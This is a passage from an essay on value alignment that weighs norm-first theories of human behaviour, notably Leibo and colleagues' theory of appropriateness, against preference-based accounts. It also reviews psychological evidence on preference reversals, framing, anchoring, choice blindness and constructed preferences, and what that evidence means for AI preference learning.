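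Most of the time, though, the children kept to their own choice. They could also say which snack they wanted before they heard any norm about snacks, and babies want milk and warmth long before that. So these studies don't show that norms develop before preferences. They better fit the narrower claim that norms develop before values. A three-year-old can insist that someone is playing a game wrong well before she can explain why fairness matters.

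*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) proposes an explanation of the protests that doesn't require children to understand norms. The children may dislike the puppet's action because it is unexpected and because they fear missing out on the approval or warm feeling that went with the original game. By the age of three, some children have learned that saying "No!" and "must" changes what other people do. Researchers could test this explanation by making the puppet's correct and incorrect actions equally familiar. If Heyes is right, sensitivity to reward comes before norms even in the experiments that supporters of the norms-first view rely on.

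In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, Brinck (2014) objects that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games provide limited evidence about how norms develop. Brinck also reviews studies of natural play, in which children negotiate as they go and don't treat norms as fixed rules. On this view, norms begin in the first year of life as a practical skill of joining in with others. That would place their origin much earlier than the puppet experiments do, but also make them harder to distinguish from a baby's wish for company.

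### Habit and the logic of appropriateness

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two ways people decide what to do. Under a logic of consequences, a person weighs the likely results of each option. Under a logic of appropriateness, she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in that situation. A junior lawyer who finds a wallet in the street could weigh the cash against the chance of getting caught, or she could hand it in because that is what a lawyer does with lost property. March and Olsen thought that much of what people do in organisations and politics is closer to the logic of appropriateness.

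Earlier writers had made similar claims about habit. The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that habits shape what people notice and want as well as what they do. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "habitus" for the dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and social position. In his account, a person's taste for opera partly reflects their home and schooling.

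*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) brings together several kinds of evidence that norms and practices come first. A distracting task impairs people's deliberate judgments but not their habitual ones. The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows, yet even their expert bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most of the makers justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". They had not solved an optimisation problem, although an engineer could describe their bows as the solution to one.

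A Jain ritual in India is another example. Worshippers place a flower on an idol, and when researchers asked why, they gave very different answers. Some wanted to become pure like the flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said the act meant nothing and was just what Jain worshippers do. The shared practice explains better than any of these reasons why they all place a flower. But it doesn't explain why each of them goes to the temple. Someone who goes mainly to please her family may still be acting on a preference.

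Habits can also come from earlier preferences. A man may whisper in libraries without thinking because he once spoke loudly in one and hated the glares. Evidence that conduct is automatic therefore shows that people aren't weighing their options at the time, but it doesn't rule out that preferences helped form the habit.

### Wants that need a practice

John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) is the usual source for the claim about constitution. Rawls described two views of rules. On the first, a rule such as "keep your receipts" sums up what has worked in past cases, and people can ignore it when they see a better option. On the second, rules define a practice and the acts that belong to it. Anyone can swing a piece of wood at a ball, but only someone playing baseball can strike out or steal a base. Philosophers now often follow John Searle and call such rules constitutive. Regulative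 rules, as Brinck explains, guide activities that could happen without them, as table manners guide eating. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) gives chess as a clear case of constitutive norms, such as the one a player breaks by moving a pawn backwards.

Many ordinary wants, like the wish to checkmate, depend on a practice. The job applicant could not want a permanent contract in a society without employers, or to win an election in one without voting. Interests can depend on practices too. It is in his interest to spell the employer's name correctly only because recruiters treat a misspelling as a sign of carelessness. Other interests depend much less on practices. A broken leg would be bad for a person even if nobody had invented football.

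The argument also does not depend on people obeying the rules. A man who cheats at chess breaks the rules to get something that only those rules make possible. A preferentist can accept all of this, as long as the machine's description of the world includes practices as well as physical objects. That description would have to include checkmate before the machine could learn that someone wanted it.

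### Acting by completing patterns

Leibo, who works at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues have developed the fullest current theory that puts norms first. They start with an adult who already knows her culture, and model her as someone with a large language model in her head. A language model predicts how a text will continue. In the same way, an actor playing the part of Alice predicts what Alice would do next, and this prediction becomes Alice's action. A decision has five steps:

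1. Alice observes her situation, which the model represents as text.
2. She retrieves memories that resemble it. They go into her "global workspace", which holds the information available for this decision.
3. She may put questions to herself, such as how long it is until her next meal. The answers also go into the workspace.
4. The network continues the text, and she does what the continuation describes.
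5. She stores the whole episode as a new memory.

If o is the observation and z₁ to z_K are the memories and answers, the model draws her action a from the probabilities

p(a | o, z₁, …, z_K)

which the network assigns to possible continuations. There is no term for reward or utility.

In the main example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. The table shows how her likely action changes with the contents of her workspace.

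| What Alice has in her workspace | What she probably does |
|---|---|
| She is hungry and likes to eat apples | Eats the apple |
| The same, and her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him | Eats the banana |
| The same as the first row, and eating apples is forbidden | Eats the banana, and avoids apples in many other situations too |
| The same as the first row, and there is a feast in an hour | Is more likely to eat nothing |

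If a plate were on the table instead of the banana, Alice would not need to recall that plates are inedible. The network learned that in training, so it would hardly ever predict that she eats one.

Leibo and colleagues treat both of March and Olsen's logics as sequences of questions that people have learned to ask.

| Rationality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
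| What would follow from each of them? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? |

They claim that calculating expected value is itself a norm of certain communities, not that people silently recite these questions. Reviewers reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. In those settings, an economist or manager who weighs the options is doing what people in that role do.

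### Conventions, sanctions and norms

The theory defines a convention as a pattern that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. If someone edited your memories of phone calls so that people answered with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello", and you became more likely to answer that way as the share of edited memories grew, you would be sensitive to convention. A better way of sharpening a knife is not a convention in this sense, because people would have a reason to repeat it even if few others did.

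A sanction is a word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. It doesn't have to reach the person it's about. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear you, but your friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave may change. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared widely enough to include strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

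People can put an explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, into words. When it is new to them, it is stored in memory and affects their behaviour only if they recall it. People follow an implicit norm, such as how far apart to stand in a conversation, without being able to state it precisely, because it has become part of the network itself. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one, and the two can conflict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the theory, gives the example of a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour and everyone drives at 75.

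Supporters of norms also use implicit norms to explain what psychologists call moral dumbfounding. When people hear about someone who cooked and ate his dead dog, many say it was wrong. They offer reasons and drop them when reminded of the facts of the story. When they run out of reasons, they laugh or stutter but keep their original judgment. Supporters of values could say that these people hold a value they can't articulate, so the example supports norms only if social disapproval explains the judgment better.

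### How preferences arise in the model

Replying to critics online, Leibo gives the example of someone who grew up hearing rock music at home, went to rock concerts with friends and rarely heard anything classical. When he asks himself what kind of person he is, he recalls these experiences and concludes that he is someone who likes rock. He then takes that conclusion into account when he chooses what to play. His preference influences the choice, but it came from the music he heard and the people around him. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar claim about morality, writing that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and mostly not the other way round.

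Preferences that arise like this can be inconsistent. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a holiday who prefers the beach to the mountains for her health, the mountains to a foreign city for adventure, and the city to the beach for intellectual interest. Each pair of options brings out a different side of her, so her preferences form a cycle. This violates the transitivity axiom, which means no utility function can represent them.

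Conversation may also distort the preferences people pass on, because we usually tell newcomers only what we like best. Suppose half of an office greets people with a hug and half with a nod, and everyone's second choice is a handshake. A newcomer will hear about hugs and nods but not handshakes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this can lead to polarisation, since people learn the extremes and not the moderate options that many would accept.

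They also argue that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can't handle a person who prefers rock one year and electronic music the next, because it assumes the reward function stays the same. This is true of the standard method, but Carroll and colleagues had already described a model in which a person's reward function changes with their experience. The difficulty therefore applies to a common simplification and not to every theory that uses rewards.

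### Alice's liking for apples

The fruit example seems to assume what the theory is supposed to explain. Alice eats the apple because her memory contains the sentence "Alice likes to eat apples", which looks very much like a preference. Leibo and colleagues can answer that she inferred the sentence from earlier episodes, as the rock fan inferred his taste. Perhaps her parents put apples in her lunch box. But then she must have eaten the first apples for some other reason. The social explanation works if she ate them because her parents gave them to her, but not if she ate them because they were sweet.

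The network also makes choices. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that they assume its choices "reflect reasonably sensible and stable preferences", and they cited the paper on direct preference optimisation, whose main result is a way to calculate a reward from a language model's probabilities before and after training. They also wrote that the network "induces a latent preference ordering", in which the most probable action is the most preferred. So the theory has no explicit utility function, but Alice still has preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose. According to the theory, these dispositions can change, and researchers should not take them as the starting point. A preferentist who wants an AI system to satisfy Alice's preferences can accept both claims.

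Hunger and pain are harder for this view to explain. Alice's workspace contains the sentence "Alice is hungry", and no norm made her hungry. Norms can affect what she does about it, such as whether she has soup for breakfast or waits to eat until everyone has a plate. But a newborn baby cries for milk without asking what a person such as itself does in a situation such as this, and a rat will press a lever for food. Both seem to respond to reward without first belonging to a culture.

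Leibo and colleagues accept that some influences are not social, such as the pain of picking up a hot coal. But they point out that people can learn from others that fire burns, and may overcome their fear of pain to take part in a ritual with fire. They also admit that their theory doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many neuroscientists connect with reward. They start with competent adults and set aside how those adults became competent, so hunger in babies doesn't contradict the theory. For the same reason, the theory can't support the claim that norms come before all preferences in time.

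### Is the theory simpler?

Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their theory and theories based on reward are both "general enough to account for all the facts". They show that their theory can reproduce anything that a theory of maximisation predicts. If Alice's workspace contains the sentence "the goal is to maximise profit", a powerful enough network will continue with whatever action maximises profit. They argue that their theory is preferable because it is simpler. Rational-choice theories need a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for each situation, while theirs needs only pattern completion.

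But the single mechanism is a language model with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on a vast amount of human writing. Much of that writing describes what people want and how they get it, so a model that has absorbed it will produce sensible wants without a separate utility function. And although the network doesn't maximise anything when Alice chooses, training still optimises a single number, adjusting the model to reduce a measure of its error.

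Leibo and colleagues reply that a realistic theory of reward also needs a network of this kind, because an agent must know what plates and apples are before it can value them. The reward function is then an extra part that someone has to design, and designers often get it wrong. This argument is good when both sides are simulating a whole society, but weaker for small problems. An economist can explain why people drive on the same side of the road just by saying that everyone wants to avoid a crash.

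It is also hard to say what behaviour the theory rules out. A person's response to a bonus can be explained by the bonus being in their workspace, and their ignoring it by some identity or norm being stronger. Leibo replies to critics that all theories are wrong in some ways and should be judged by their usefulness. His opponents have a similar problem, because a utility function over complete futures can also fit almost any behaviour.

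The claim about implicit norms comes closest to a risky prediction. Leibo and colleagues write that "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection", and that sound arguments are no better at changing them than unsound ones. Suppose a lifelong meat eater reads one book about factory farming and never wants meat again. If many people changed like this, it would count against the claim. Its defenders could say that the book changed her answer to "What kind of person am I?", but if they explain every such case this way, they are predicting very little.

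### Norms that rest on preferences

Rational-choice theorists instead explain norms in terms of preferences. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis considers two people whose phone call is cut off. If both call back, both find the line busy, and if neither does, they lose touch. Each is happy to call or wait as long as the other does the opposite. A convention, such as that the original caller rings back, solves this coordination problem because everyone expects others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do. The opposite convention would have worked equally well, so Lewis can explain why conventions are arbitrary while starting from preferences and expectations.

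The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri extended this approach to norms that require people to give something up. In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), she argued that people follow a social norm because they prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to do the same and believe that enough others think they should and may punish them if they don't. A woman who would rather drop her sandwich wrapper in an empty park may carry it home if she believes that other visitors do so and would disapprove of her littering. If she finds the park covered in litter, her preference changes, although the rule is the same.

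Conditional preferences can keep a norm in place and then suddenly end it. Suppose everyone in an office shakes hands but would prefer to nod. Two people who both shake hands get 1 point each, two who both nod get 4 each, and a mismatch gets them 0. Someone who expects a share s of colleagues to nod can expect 4s points from nodding and 1 − s from offering a hand, so she will nod only if s is above 20%. Until then, everyone keeps shaking hands even though they would all be better off nodding, but once enough people expect the change, it happens quickly.

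Leibo and colleagues object that the result depends on numbers the researcher has to invent. If nodding were worth 2 points instead of 4, the threshold would be 33%. Their theory attributes the same pattern to the weight of precedent. A single person who nods adds too few precedents to change what others predict, while a large enough group can change it at once. They cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. Both accounts allow for such tipping points, so the experiment isn't evidence for one over the other.

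| Account | Why people keep to a norm | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | They expect others to do so and prefer to match them | What each outcome is worth to each person |
| Bicchieri | They prefer to, if others do so and think that they should | People's expectations and conditional preferences |
| Leibo and colleagues | It is the likeliest continuation, given precedents and sanctions | A trained network, memories and questions |

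Some psychologists also start from individuals who want things. *I Know I Should*, a summary of a 2025 symposium by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, includes a theory that Sydney Levine developed with three others. It begins with self-interested people who need one another's help and therefore look for agreements that benefit everyone. Bargaining over every encounter would take too long, so people use rules as shortcuts. The theory explains exceptions naturally. If a man with a bleeding hand walks to the front of the queue in a pharmacy, most people let him, because they would have agreed to that exception in advance. Leibo and colleagues can say that people have learned this exception too, but that explanation is less convincing for emergencies that nobody has met before.

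### Dissent and harmful norms

If people do what others like them do, it is puzzling that anyone refuses, as even schoolchildren often do. *All the fun stuff, the teachers say, 'that's dangerous!'*, a review of research on play at school, reports that children break playground rules they disagree with, especially when no teacher is watching. Some English pupils knew they were banned from walking on the sports field, and mocked the rule in protest by keeping one foot on the grass and the other on the tarmac.

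Leibo and colleagues deny that their theory turns people into "culturally programmed dopes". Everyone has several identities, and these can conflict. A slave owner's neighbour may learn from his town that owning slaves is normal and from his church that all souls are equal. If he asks what a person like him does, he might answer differently as a Christian than as a townsman. March and Olsen thought that demands for reform often come from such appeals to identity. The network can also combine several influences into an action that none of them suggested, which leaves room for new ideas.

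Reformers then need others to join them, because on this theory one person can't change a norm alone. Institutions sometimes help. American states legalised gay marriage at different times, so researchers could compare attitudes before and after, and they found that legalisation itself changed attitudes. Informal disapproval also contributed to the rapid change in norms about smoking in public. These accounts of how norms change are plausible, but they explain less about why one townsman listens to his church while his neighbour in the same church listens to the town. Leibo and colleagues would look for the answer in the men's different memories, while a supporter of values would say that one of them took equality more seriously.

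Bicchieri's account is useful when people follow a harmful norm that few of them like. In 1993, Prentice and Miller reported that many Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. This misjudgment gave each of them a reason to go along with the drinking. If Bicchieri is right, telling students what their classmates really think could weaken the norm before anyone changes their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues could expect the same result, since the news would enter the students' workspaces, but Bicchieri's account identifies the belief that needs correcting.

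Leibo and colleagues discuss harmful norms as "pathological appropriateness". In one study they cite, women were more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. Everyone involved may think it appropriate for a woman to take the minutes, even if it is unfair to her. They add that norms can suppress political talk that would reveal how unpopular a dictator is, and that many societies once considered slavery appropriate. So they do not claim that whatever a community approves of is good. They also think there is no standpoint outside every culture from which to judge whether a norm is good.

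Leibo goes further in his online replies, where he says that people can't easily tell which of their own culture's moral rules are important and which are silly, because they punish violations of both in the same way. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) give some reason to doubt this in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*. They showed three-year-olds, four-year-olds and university students a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game wrongly. In every age group, viewers' pupils responded differently to the two kinds of violation. Viewers also paid attention to the victim of the moral violation. The three-year-olds may already have learned this distinction from adults, and a mistake in a game is much milder than breaking a religious taboo. Still, the result suggests that people can notice harm to a victim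 as well as a breach of the rules.

The victim matters for judging norms as well as for explaining them. Someone who thinks slavery was wrong even when most of a slave owner's neighbours approved of it needs a standard that does not depend on their approval, and the interests of the people he enslaved are an obvious candidate. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the decision to count those interests equally belongs to a particular morality with its own history. That may be true, but slavery made the enslaved people worse off whether or not anyone around them had learned to count their interests.

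## Whether preferences exist before people are asked

The machine in Russell's assistance game tries to learn a ranking that the human already has. Hausman's view requires less, but choices are good evidence of people's interests only if people would choose much the same however they were asked. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly by asking people for the same preference in two ways and checking whether the answers agree.

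### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair looked like this:

- The safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The big-prize bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

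The safe bet and the big-prize bet are each worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour after choosing between paired bets, the students saw each bet alone, imagined owning a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. They had chosen each kind of bet about half the time, but they priced the big-prize bet higher 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the big-prize bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals, because the students had rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong in those pairs as in pairs where their choices and prices agreed.

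Suppose one student chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the big-prize bet at $7, roughly in line with the averages. His prices imply that

1. the big-prize bet is exactly as good to him as $7,
2. $7 is better than $4, and
3. $4 is exactly as good to him as the safe bet.

He should therefore prefer the big-prize bet, but he chose the safe one. The inconsistency could also cost him money. Someone could sell him the big-prize bet for $7, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for $4. He would have no bet and $3 less than he started with.

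Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these answers. Suppose a share p of students truly prefer the safe bet, and that students sometimes misreport their ranking, at one rate when they choose and at another when they name prices. To fit the answers, p × (1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.32, but it can never be above 0.25. The closest the model can come is p = 0.5, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. They were not:

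| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the big-prize bet higher | Chose the big-prize bet, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the experiment with real bets, 14 students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the third. After a student named a price for a bet, a roulette wheel produced an offer. He sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as his price and otherwise played it, so he had nothing to gain by misstating what the bet was worth to him.

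People seem to have relied on different features of the bets when choosing and when pricing. In the experiment with buying prices, people chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the big-prize bet had the larger possible loss, but 34% of the time when it had the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The size of the prize affected prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting with the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. One student said that choosing and bidding gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

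*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott considered thirteen possible explanations, including that the students were confused, had no reason to take imaginary bets seriously, or distrusted psychologists. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the other one higher 56% of the time without a financial incentive and 70% of the time with one. Incentives clearly did not remove the effect, though some economists have since questioned whether this measure shows that they made it stronger. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also reports reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

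### Which assumption fails

The student's choice contradicts his prices only if preferences are transitive and a person's ranking does not depend on how they are asked, an assumption psychologists call procedure invariance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two assumptions in 1990 by adding a sum of cash between the two prices.

Suppose the sum is $5, and the student also chooses between $5 and each bet. He has already chosen the safe bet over the big-prize bet, so if he now takes the big-prize bet over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, his choices form a cycle. They violate transitivity regardless of the prices he gave. If he instead takes $5 over the big-prize bet, his choices contain no cycle, but he contradicts the $7 price he gave that bet. If he takes the safe bet over $5, he contradicts the $4 price he gave the safe bet.

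Only 10% of the reversals that Tversky and his colleagues could sort in this way were cycles. In about 84%, people had overpriced the big-prize bet relative to their own choices, and in the remaining 6% they had only underpriced the safe bet. Procedure invariance was therefore the assumption that usually failed. The researchers suggested that people give more weight to a dollar prize when they must answer in dollars. They found similar reversals without any risk, when people compared a smaller payment soon with a larger one years later.

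This is a bigger problem for preference learning than a cycle would be. A machine that learned from this student's choices and one that learned from his prices would each find a fairly orderly ranking, but they would recommend different bets to him.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change people's choices even when the type of question stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second,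 there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The wording determines which reference point people use. Suppose saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme is better. Losing 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble is better.

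Some researchers think the effect arises partly because "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200". David Mandel found in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200", but Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found it in 2016 after removing the ambiguity. The effect also seems to be smaller than first reported. When teams in the Many Labs project (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, the framing effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. A difference of that size would result if 63% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 37% under the other.

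Tversky and Kahneman's next problem offers some support for the preferentist view. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, although it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another 86 people saw the totals, all of them chose the better combination. They all preferred more money to less, and most people in the first group had probably not added up the amounts.

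### Arbitrary prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay. In one experiment, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars for products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They said whether they would pay that price, then named the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. But almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

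The overall level of the students' offers was partly arbitrary, but the differences between their offers for different products made sense. Ariely and colleagues warn that this combination can give "an illusion of order". An economist who looked only at the offers would see people offering more for better products and might conclude that they already knew what a keyboard was worth to them.

Lack of experience did not seem to explain this. In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise, and then one group was asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Asked next to name their own price, the first group wanted about 40 cents on average and the second about 60, and both wanted more for longer noises. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same three researchers, describes a case in which people were unsure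 whether an experience was good or bad. Students heard that their professor would give a poetry reading, and some were asked whether they would pay to attend, others whether they would attend if paid. Once they learned it was free, about a third of the first group wanted to come, compared with fewer than a tenth of the second.

Later studies of anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant starting number on people's answers) have had mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of prices in 2021 and found a moderate effect on average, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably unusually large. Anchors have a stronger effect on guesses about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, and in the Many Labs project that effect was larger than in the original study.

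### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

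People described the swapped faces as confidently and in as much detail as the faces they had chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. However, more recent measurements of people's pupils suggest that some of those who say nothing do register the swap.

The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the participants tried their choice again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

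These results are better evidence about people's explanations than about their preferences. Someone may have preferred one face for a moment and then forgotten which it was, and most people would be content with either jam. Wu describes later experiments that are more relevant. In some, people came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen, and in others, secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote. Genuine choices can have a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* reviews studies in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference had been weak or uncertain.

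### Survey answers without opinions

A person who changes her answer may also never have had a view. The political scientist Philip Converse studied this in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things such as electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed their answers, but answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers two years apart.

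That pattern would be strange if people were gradually changing their minds, because a correlation of 0.2 over two years would then fall to about 0.04 over four. Suppose instead that 20% of people have a firm view, split evenly between the two sides, and the rest toss a coin each time. Then 60% will give the same answer in any two interviews, and the correlation will be 0.2 however far apart the interviews are. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the people he studied had a stable opinion on this question. He called the other answers non-attitudes.

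People give opinions about things that don't exist. George Bishop and his colleagues invented a "Public Affairs Act of 1975" and asked residents of Cincinnati about it. About a third said they were for or against repealing it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say they don't know.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse had mistaken bad questions for missing opinions. A person with a clear view about housing and a different one about electricity has no good way to answer a question about both. In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder supported him by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same subject. The averages were much more stable than single answers and predicted votes better. But averaging would also increase stability if Converse were right, because the random answers would largely cancel out. In the example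 above, averaging 20 such questions would raise the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.83 if people with firm views took the same side on all of them. Greater stability alone therefore doesn't show that most people have opinions.

### What it means to construct a preference

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form their preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations the situation brings to mind. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had described how this could work in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They argued that people know several ways of deciding and choose among them partly to save effort. Someone comparing two flats may weigh rent against space and noise. Faced with thirty, she may first discard every flat above a certain rent, possibly including the one she would have picked after weighing everything. The length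 of the list can therefore change her choice even though her goals are the same.

This account is often confused with two other claims, that people have no preferences and that their preferences are fixed but noisy. The three lead to different predictions.

| Account | What lies behind an answer | If someone repeats the question | If someone asks in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but noisy preference | One ranking, plus random error | Answers vary around the same ranking | The typical answer stays the same |
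| Constructed preference | Goals, tastes and memories, which the person combines to suit the task | Answers may be quite stable | Answers shift in a predictable direction |
| Non-attitude | Nothing that bears on the question | Answers vary almost at random | Answers follow chance or irrelevant details |

The constructive account fits preference reversals best, since the reversals mostly go in one direction and people give similar answers when the question stays the same. But the reversals don't show that people construct everything when asked, because the students in these experiments already wanted to win money and thought deaths were bad. They seem to have constructed the trade-off between a better chance and a larger prize, or between certainty and risk. That would place the instability mainly in the "commensurate" stage of the evaluate–commensurate–decide model.

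The difference also affects what a researcher can learn from inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it may be reasonable to record a weak preference for A. That makes sense when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, but less so when the person is guessing or chooses A only because it comes first on the page. The Boltzmann rule could assign the same reward gap in all three cases.

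If people construct their answers when they are asked, the person asking is partly responsible for those answers. *Constructive Alignment* calls elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation". A careful interviewer who mentions the loss as well as the prize may help someone form a preference that lasts, but she still influences what that preference is.

### Preferences that people discover

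Plott, who had set out to discredit preference reversals in 1979, later developed the best-known defence of the view that preferences exist before people are asked. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and good incentives to find out what they are. Their choices in an unfamiliar situation may look impulsive or random at first, but become more consistent with experience. Eventually, people also learn to expect consistent behaviour from others.

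Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found support for this in markets. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals had persisted through all of Grether and Plott's variations, but that Cox and Grether made them less common. In their repeated auctions, people saw the market price after each round, and by the fifth round the usual one-sided pattern of reversals had largely disappeared.

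John List found something similar at a sports memorabilia show in 2003. He randomly gave each person one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference, about half should have swapped. Around 45% of professional dealers did, but only about 23% of other visitors. Most of the other visitors preferred whichever souvenir they already had, while the dealers were almost free of this bias.

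Consistency after practice could have another cause, though. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous market price, even when that price gave no information about how much they would enjoy the item. They called this "shaping". A group that starts with a high price may then settle on a higher valuation than a group that starts with a low one, just as the students' prices followed their digits, yet each group would look as if it had discovered its preferences.

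Markets also provide much better conditions for learning than most of life. A dealer who trades souvenirs every week soon finds out what his mistakes cost. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may face that choice only once, and will never see how the other life would have gone. Even if Plott is right about markets, an AI system could not assume that people have already discovered their preferences about careers, children or politics.

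Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people have "inherent" preferences, which exist before they encounter the options and may stay dormant until then. He had earlier shown that the options on offer also affect choices, because people tend to favour a middle one, such as a medium pillow when the shop also sells soft and firm ones. A customer may choose the medium pillow for that reason, but whether she sleeps well on it depends on her neck and her habits. In 2011, Simonson and Aner Sela reported that identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did in their liking for things such as chocolate, mustard and jazz, which suggests that genes influence these tastes.

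Simonson and the constructivists can both be right, because inherent preferences are mostly likings and the experiments on construction mostly study choices and prices. A person can have a stable tendency to enjoy grapefruit and no stable price for grapefruit jam. For an AI system, this is a reason to learn from how people respond after they have lived with something for a while, as well as from what they choose in advance. (That would not help with choices whose results people never experience, such as what happens to a forest after their death.)

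### Choices that agree across frames

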